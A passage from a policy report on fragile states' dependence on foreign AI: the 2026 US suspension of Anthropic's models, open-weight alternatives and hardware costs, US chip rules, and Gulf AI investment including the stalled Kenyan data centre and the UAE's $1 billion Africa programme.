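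Anthropic complied with the order but objected in public. It argued that a narrow flaw shouldn't lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Some observers saw the order as punishment for the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Kahn also quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

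Access returned in stages:

- On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations have Mythos 5 back.
- On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after the order, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.
- On July 1 Fable 5 became available again worldwide. The company was still discussing access to Mythos 5 with the government for the rest of its partners, including those abroad.

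Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company also promised government testers earlier access to future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

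### What the order showed dependent countries

The immediate harm to fragile states was probably tiny. The models had been out for three days, so hardly anyone could have built a public service on them, and a ministry that had tried could go back to an older model. If the government had issued the order a year later, or applied it to every Claude model, the harm could have been much greater.

Governments learned that a place on a developer's list guarantees very little. Kenya was on Anthropic's list throughout, but Kenyans still lost both models. Okhodjaev distinguishes two ways this happened. The order named foreign individuals, while a foreign bank, which has no nationality in this sense, lost access because Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Nobody had made a decision about the bank or its country, so the bank's government had no decision to contest.

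The next such order could be easier to sustain. The June shutdown also hurt American customers, who had good reason to complain to their own government. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer American voters would object.

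The US government can also delay access without issuing an order. In late June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and until July 9 only about 20 vetted organisations could use the model. A White House spokesperson said afterwards that companies need no approval to release a model. Okhodjaev describes the result as formally voluntary but close to prior approval in practice. A country that isn't among the first users has to wait whether the delay is voluntary or required.

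Whether export-control law covers the use of a model over the internet is still unsettled. A court might eventually rule that it doesn't, but a hospital that needs the model immediately can't wait for that ruling.

Data exposure is a more frequent danger than withdrawal of access. Okhodjaev points out that a bank that sends customer records to a foreign model is exposed every day, because it can't control who sees the data abroad. A ministry could address much of both problems by removing names from data before sending it and by designing essential services to work on an older or weaker model.

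### Who received Mythos for defence

Anthropic's Mythos model is the clearest case of a developer choosing its users one by one. Anthropic names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in its defensive programme, Project Glasswing. About 40 companies received the model first, followed by British banks. No organisation based in a fragile country, including any government or central bank, is known to have received it.

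There are decent reasons to limit who gets access and to favour big software companies. Each new recipient is another place from which criminals could steal access, and poorly paid officials are easier to bribe. In some fragile states, the security services would be the first to ask for the model, even though they are the least suitable recipients. The big software companies can also protect more people per licence, because their patches reach users in every country.

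A central bank may run payment software that no large company has examined. Its engineers can't rely on Fable 5 to look for flaws, because the model's safeguards block security requests that might be defensive along with plainly harmful ones, and send them to a weaker model. Institutions that already have the best defences therefore get a more capable defensive tool than a bank in Lagos does.

Anthropic or one of its partners could reduce this gap without giving anyone else access to the model. They could test the payment systems that several African central banks use and send the results privately to the maintainers. The maintainers would also need money and technical help to make the repairs, which may take a weak institution months.

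### How far open-weight models weaken this control

None of these decisions affects open-weight models that users have already downloaded. The best-known alternatives to the American services are Chinese model families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. The June episode also shows a limit on what Washington can achieve by controlling one company. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese open-weight model could already do what had alarmed the government, but that was one narrow task and doesn't mean that Kimi is as capable as Mythos.

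A supplier can't block access to an open model or supervise how it is used, so an open model protects a health ministry from being cut off, just as it protected Mali's intelligence service.

#### The hardware it takes

The user still needs chips. A rough rule gives the memory that a model requires:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A small model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, needs 4 gigabytes of memory when each is stored in four bits, and can run on a good laptop. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open models, needs 500 gigabytes for its weights alone, which takes at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each.

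A server with eight such chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about 10 kilowatts. Most governments could afford one, but keeping it powered, cooled and repaired would be harder. It could serve a ministry, though not a whole country.

A ministry can rent a server instead, but the cloud company can then switch it off. This is still better than depending on a closed model, because the ministry can take its copy of the model to another provider. In January 2024 the American government proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign users' identities and report to it any that train large models with dangerous cyber abilities. Okhodjaev found no final version of the rule.

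#### Dependence on Chinese developers

A ministry that runs a Chinese model in its own country doesn't depend on a Chinese data centre, but it still depends on the developer for new versions. It must also trust the developer, because it has no independent way to find out what the developer trained the model to do. Okhodjaev considers this dependence deeper in one respect than the risk of losing access, because no interruption ever reveals it.

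Okhodjaev warns that for a bank already exposed to American sanctions, adopting technology from a country under US scrutiny is a risk it has to assess. Lebanese banks, which foreign banks already treat warily, might reasonably decide that a free model from such a country isn't worth raising further questions.

Like the World Bank, Okhodjaev sees value in a second supplier, and an open model could fill that role. A ministry could buy the better foreign service for daily work and keep a tested open model in reserve for tasks that can't stop.

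#### The November rule on remote use of chips

American chip policy can affect even this reserve. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

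The rule may slow the arrival of new Chinese models in Africa, though it doesn't forbid anyone there to download them. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A year-old model would do for a ministry that uses Kimi to summarise case files, but a team that uses it to defend a payment system would be worse off, because attackers may have something newer.

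The rule could also affect where companies build data centres. A data centre in a poor country needs large customers to cover its costs, and Chinese AI companies would be among the few that could fill it. A developer that wants both Chinese customers and advanced American chips now has to ask the US government for permission first.

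## What Gulf investment brings and what control comes with it

A poor country that wants its own data centre needs somebody to pay for it years before it earns anything. Commercial banks are usually reluctant, and Chinese state banks lend much less in Africa than they did a decade ago. The Gulf states have money from oil and gas, and they want to become major suppliers of AI. They have announced far more in poorer countries than they are known to have built, and very little of it is meant for fragile states.

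### The Gulf's AI companies

| Body | Country | State money behind it | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns part of it | Data centres and AI systems for governments |
| MGX | UAE | Mubadala and G42 founded it in 2024 | Investing in AI developers, chips and data centres |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | The Public Investment Fund created it in 2025 | Data centres and Arabic models |
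| Qai | Qatar | The Qatar Investment Authority launched it in 2025 | Computing infrastructure |

Gulf investment comes from sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. A fund buys shares in an AI company or lends to it, and the company spends the money on chips and buildings. Ministries and state-owned firms are often among its first customers, so one government can be the company's owner, lender and customer. Such a company can wait longer for a profit than most private firms. Its owner may accept a lower return in exchange for political influence, but may also pull out for political reasons.

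In the UAE the link to the state is especially close. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. Microsoft, which owns part of G42, calls it "the UAE's sovereign AI company".

The UAE has only about 11 million people, too few to support an AI industry of the size it wants. The National's *UAE investment set to boost Africa's AI infrastructure* quotes the analyst Rachel Ziemba, who thinks the country wants to develop a complete set of AI technology it can export. Another analyst, Robert Mogielnicki, describes its African investments as high-risk bets that could pay off financially and strategically.

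Poor countries also attract investors because they have few older systems to replace. M42, an Abu Dhabi health company backed by G42 and Mubadala, signed a ten-year contract with Botswana in 2026 to digitise health records and run a national genetics programme. Its chief executive spoke of countries that could "leapfrog legacy systems", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's M42 partners with Botswana health ministry, marking Africa entry* (2026). The first company to digitise a country's records has no existing supplier to displace, and later competitors would have to displace it.

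Saudi Arabia and Qatar have so far mostly built at home and made deals with rich countries, so the evidence on Gulf investment in poorer countries is mainly about the UAE.

### A billion dollars for Africa

In November 2025 Abu Dhabi's crown prince announced at the G20 summit in Johannesburg that the UAE would put $1 billion into AI in Africa. Semafor's *UAE pledges $1B in AI investment into Africa* (2025) said the money would go to education, agriculture, health care, digital identity and climate adaptation, and that the UAE was already Africa's fourth-largest investor. Split evenly among 54 African countries, the money would come to less than $20 million each.

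The official announcement, PR Newswire's *UAE launches $1 billion 'AI for Development' initiative* (2025), puts the UAE's foreign aid agency and the Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX) in charge. ADEX leads the programme, and its normal job is to lend foreigners money to buy Emirati products, so the word "investment" is misleading. Global Trade Alert's *ADEX announces USD 1 billion in financing* accordingly classes the programme as an export incentive for Emirati firms and rates it as harmful, meaning harmful to competing suppliers from other countries rather than to Africans.

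The fullest account of the terms is *Adex leads joint UAE-Africa initiative leveraging AI to advance development* (2025), an article The National produced in partnership with ADEX's parent fund. The programme will combine export credit with blended finance, in which public money takes on some of the risk to attract private investors. It is meant to give Emirati technology firms access to new markets, and its projects must be commercially viable as well as useful. The article calls the programme "African co-owned" but doesn't explain what Africans will own.

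In an earlier export credit deal, ADEX and Standard Chartered, the bank that also financed Uganda's Huawei cameras, lent Angola $90 million for two data centres, a national cloud and a data analysis platform. According to TRENDS MENA, the contractor is Presight, a G42 company. In an arrangement like this, lenders can pay most of the money directly to an Emirati contractor, so the borrowing government never controls it but owes the full amount. The borrower can still get a good deal if the system works and the price is fair. But when a loan is tied to one supplier, the price is hard to judge because no other company can bid.

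#### What has happened since

The organisers planned to use 2026 to agree on projects with African governments, find other investors and start designing the first "Smart Resilient Future Zones". In these areas, Emirati companies would work with local ministries to develop tools for farming and education. On November 18, 2026, about a year after the launch, ADEX held an event in Abu Dhabi to present the programme again and discuss how to finance projects (CNN Business Arabic's *أبوظبي تستعرض مبادرة بمليار دولار لدعم الذكاء الاصطناعي في إفريقيا* (2026)). There appears to be no public record of a signed project, payment or finished building under the programme.

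This means nobody outside the programme can yet judge its terms, and African governments shouldn't count the $1 billion in their budgets. It doesn't prove the programme has failed, because a year is a short time for infrastructure.

Other Emirati deals in Africa are easy to confuse with the programme. Emarat Al Youm's *«أبوظبي للتنمية» يوقع اتفاقية تعاون في موزمبيق* (2026) reports that ADEX's parent fund agreed in November 2026 to provide $500 million for development in Mozambique. Mozambique was on the World Bank's last list of fragile states, but the agreement covers general development priorities and isn't known to include any AI.

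The clearest Emirati AI plan for a fragile state is in Burkina Faso. In April, Presight (2026) announced memoranda of understanding with Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Gabon. Burkina Faso's memorandum covers AI for public services, treasury management tools, a national cybersecurity framework, training for engineers and a start-up centre, according to MEA Tech Watch. Developing Telecoms lists eight more African countries where Presight has partnerships or pilots. Of these, only the Republic of Congo was on the Bank's last list.

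A memorandum does not normally commit anyone to spending money. If this one becomes a contract, a company controlled from Abu Dhabi would help run the treasury of a military government and design the defences that protect it. The company would know a great deal about the state's weaknesses, and few Burkinabe officials would be able to check its work.

### The Kenyan data centre

The best-documented Gulf project in Africa was planned for Kenya but never built. Kenya is more stable than any country on the World Bank's list and has one of the continent's strongest technology sectors.

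During Kenyan President William Ruto's visit to Washington in May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a package of digital investments worth an initial $1 billion. G42 would arrange the money and, with partners, build a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. The centre would run Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and open within 24 months of the final agreements. The package also included a language model in Swahili and English, internet cables, training for every government employee and a laboratory for start-ups.

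In return, Kenya would adopt a "cloud-first" policy that encouraged ministries and state-owned companies to move their data and computing to the cloud. Until the Kenyan centre was ready, the parties would work towards letting Kenya use cloud services from the UAE. Kenya might therefore have started to depend on foreign servers before it had any of the promised ones at home.

The parties signed only a letter of intent that week, and construction had not started by September 2025. In late April 2026 Ruto told local leaders that the centre would take up a third of Kenya's installed capacity, or about 1,000 megawatts. He said running it would mean they had to "shut off power for half the country", according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

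Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gave another explanation. Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year. People familiar with the negotiations said the talks broke down when the government couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted.

#### Was there enough electricity?

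Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* reports that the planned centre was to use 100 megawatts in its first phase, with a long-term goal of 1,000 megawatts.

| | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| First phase of the data centre | 100 |
| Long-term goal | 1,000 |
| Output of all plants at Olkaria | about 950 |
| Kenya's record peak demand, January 2026 | 2,444 |
| Kenya's installed capacity | 3,000 to 3,840 |

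The range for installed capacity reflects different sources. The highest figure comes from Global Finance's *Kenya's Power Grid Limits Tech Growth*.

Ruto's remark about switching off half the country was roughly right for the long-term goal. A 1,000-megawatt centre would use power equal to about 40 percent of Kenya's peak demand, which is more than Olkaria produces. The first phase would need only about 4 percent, which wouldn't require cuts on that scale. That is still a lot for one customer, and Kenya has less spare capacity than the table suggests because dams run low and the wind drops.

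The budget supports the same conclusion. A data centre usually costs very roughly $10 million per megawatt to build, excluding AI chips, so $1 billion pays for about 100 megawatts. A 1,000-megawatt centre would have needed many times what the companies announced, which means nobody had yet offered to finance the project whose failure Ruto was explaining in 2026.

#### Who would pay if the customers didn't come?

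The companies' request makes sense if they doubted that Kenyan businesses would buy enough, because a guarantee moves the risk of weak demand from the company to taxpayers. To use invented figures, suppose the centre costs $150 million a year, including a return for its investors, and private customers spend $60 million. A guarantee would make the government, rather than the investors, cover the remaining $90 million, even if its ministries used only $30 million worth of services.

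The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* calls such a request unusual for a large cloud company. It suggests that Kenya's private market was too small for the project and that financiers wanted a guaranteed income in a risky region. This explanation is plausible, but the article gives no source for it. Kenyans have reason to be wary, since they already pay for private power plants to stand ready even when their electricity isn't needed.

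Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and may have favoured one side, but other evidence supports their account. Officials told Semafor that Kenya's technology ministry had asked the Treasury in 2025 to release the funding the project required, and that the Treasury didn't approve it. When Kenyan officials and Microsoft executives met in August 2025, it became clear that the centre wouldn't open on time. All this happened months before Ruto spoke publicly about electricity.

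Ruto also had a motive to blame the grid. He was using the data centre to justify a $38 billion plan for power stations and other infrastructure, paid for partly by selling state assets. He faces an election in 2027, and building power stations is easier to campaign on than having refused to guarantee a foreign company's income.

The payment dispute is therefore a better explanation than limited electricity for why the first phase stalled, though limited electricity is a good explanation of why the full project was never realistic this decade. The two problems may have made each other worse. Investors who expect to expand tenfold will spend more upfront on land, cables and cooling, and if the grid can't support the expansion, they will want more security for the money they have already spent.

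Smaller projects have gone ahead. In September 2026 the American company Digital Realty opened a data centre in Nairobi, according to allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026). A subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa has been building a 44-megawatt centre nearby. Both companies rent space to many customers and could find enough demand without a known government guarantee. Their projects suggest that the grid can support data centres of moderate size.

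Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*, attributes the stalling of the Olkaria project to power constraints. The Greek firm, Amaco, plans to avoid these constraints by running its data centre entirely off the national grid. This is still only a proposal, and proposals for Kenyan data centres have a poor record.

#### Where the project stands

Global Finance called the project abandoned, but John Tanui, the senior official at Kenya's information ministry, told Bloomberg that nobody had withdrawn it and that its scale "still requires some structuring". In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described it as stalled. A month later, Microsoft told staff at its Nairobi development centre that engineering there would end, according to *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its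 Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026). Under the 2024 package, that centre, which then had 500 employees, was to mentor East African start-ups. The closure may be unrelated to Olkaria, but it makes the original package harder to revive.

Kenya lost less than it might have, because it has no half-finished building to maintain and no yearly bill for capacity it can't use. A fragile state would face a harder choice, because investors would want a larger guarantee from a government they trust less. South Sudan couldn't credibly promise to buy cloud services for ten years when it struggles to pay its civil servants. An outside guarantor such as the World Bank could make the promise believable, but if the country defaulted, it would normally have to repay the guarantor.

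### Washington's hold on the Gulf

The UAE can offer AI infrastructure to others only while the United States lets it have the chips. Washington has used this power to change whom the UAE does business with. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to sell its Chinese holdings and remove Huawei equipment from its systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

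In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a broader AI framework. The UAE would get large numbers of American chips and would match its spending at home with investment in American data centres. The first advanced Nvidia chips under the new partnership had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. G42 is testing a system that lets American officials see in real time who is using its chips.

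The United States loosened its control in July 2026, when the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), moved the UAE to the group of countries that can use the most exceptions to its licensing rules. The Bureau cited Emirati support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Global Sanctions, *US eases UAE export controls*, 2026).

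The new rule has a separate arrangement for advanced computing, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains, so the UAE still cannot buy whatever it likes, despite what some press reports suggested. The Emirati government and certain companies can receive AI chips without a licence, but only because the United States has approved them by name (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026)). Washington now exercises its power mostly by deciding whom to approve. It could presumably withdraw a company's approval, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed how quickly it can act even when allies lose access.

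The UAE's new status doesn't pass to its customers. American rules still apply to sending American chips on to a third country, and several fragile states, including Lebanon, South Sudan and DR Congo, are under US arms embargoes, so sending them advanced chips requires a licence. An Emirati company could more easily serve these countries from data centres in Abu Dhabi, but the countries would then depend on both the UAE and the United States.

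### Gulf money in American companies

The Gulf has some power over American firms too, because training frontier models takes enormous amounts of capital and few investors can invest several billion dollars at once. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but they are minority stakes, so it can't order any of the three to serve a country or change a safeguard.

Gulf investors' influence comes mainly from the possibility that they will invest more. In a 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the prospect of money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company, though he favoured seeking the investment. A developer in that position might hesitate to publish a report that embarrasses an investor's government. Anthropic's 2026 report linking Emirati officials to an influence operation against UN experts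 on Sudan is evidence that this doesn't always happen.

Money also flows from America to the Gulf. Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, or roughly $1,400 per person, compared with less than $20 per person in the Kenyan package. The embassy puts the UAE's total commitment to its partnership with the United States at $1.4 trillion, 1,400 times the programme for Africa. Such pledges can include plans that never happen, but their relative sizes are a fair indication of where both sides expect to make money.

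Each side can hurt the other, so neither can easily dictate terms. A recipient in Africa has much less to bargain with. Presight would lose one small customer if Burkina Faso cancelled a contract, but if Presight left, the country's treasury might lose the system it uses to track its payments.

### What a recipient can keep control of

Gulf suppliers know that governments worry about dependence, and they sell a product to address it. In January 2026, G42 (2026) introduced "Digital Embassies", which keep a state's data under that state's law wherever the servers are. The name refers to the legal protection that embassies have abroad. This arrangement could help a government at war move its records to safety, as Ukraine did, without giving up legal control.

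But legal control is only useful if the host honours it. An African ministry that fell out with Abu Dhabi could legally own its data and still be unable to access it, and would probably have to argue its case in a foreign court or before arbitrators. Encryption could stop the host from reading the files if only the ministry held the keys, but the host could still switch off the servers.

Some protections are easy to ask for at the start. The ministry could keep a current copy of its records in the country or with another supplier, pay for what it uses instead of guaranteeing a minimum, and publish the price so that others can compare it. Botswana's ten-year contract might be reasonable for a stable state with experienced negotiators, but a government that may not last ten years should sign for two or three.

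### The war with Iran

A government that moves its services to the Gulf also takes on the Gulf's risks. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at targets across the region. Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. Cloud services failed, taking some banks and payment apps in the region offline, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

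Large cloud companies spread a service over several buildings so that it can survive the loss of one, for example in a fire. This works less well when an enemy targets all of them. If Kenya had already moved its government services to the UAE, as the interim plan allowed, officials in Nairobi might have lost access to their files because of a war 3,000 kilometres away.

The war interrupted the oil and gas exports that pay for the sovereign funds, which gave Gulf governments reason to cut back, but there is little sign that they cut back on AI. Presight announced its three African memoranda on April 2, the chips arrived by May, and M42 signed its contract with Botswana in August. The embassy still expects the first 500 megawatts of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi to start running in 2026. This evidence all comes from governments and companies that want to appear unaffected, and announcements are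 a poor measure of spending. Investors also rarely announce the projects they drop, and African projects would be among the easiest to drop.

### Accusations over Sudan

The UAE's role in Sudan raises a more serious doubt about whether it is a suitable partner for fragile states. In January 2024 a panel of UN experts said there were credible accusations that the UAE had sent weapons several times a week to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) through eastern Chad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had seen the UAE send more weapons that year, including Chinese-made drones. The United States has accused the RSF of genocide.

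The UAE denies arming either side. It says its flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid and that it wants a ceasefire and a civilian government. Other foreign states have armed Sudan's army-led government, and the United States has accused it of war crimes. In 2025 that government took the UAE to the International Court of Justice for complicity in genocide. The court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the accusation was true. It had no jurisdiction because the UAE had never accepted the clause of the Genocide Convention that would have let it hear the case. Both governments have tried to use the ruling in their favour.

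No public evidence connects G42, Presight or the $1 billion programme with the war. But a fragile state has to consider what a supplier's owner might want later, and G42's chairman is also responsible for the UAE's national security. A register of citizens, a map of the treasury's payments or a plan of the country's cyber defences would help anyone who wanted to influence a future civil war there.

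The same caution should apply to American, Chinese and Russian suppliers, whose governments have also intervened in other countries' wars. A fragile state could still buy Emirati software for forecasting crops or reading X-rays with little risk, since neither reveals much about the state. But it would be wise to keep its population register and army payroll away from any foreign supplier whose government might support its opponents in a war.
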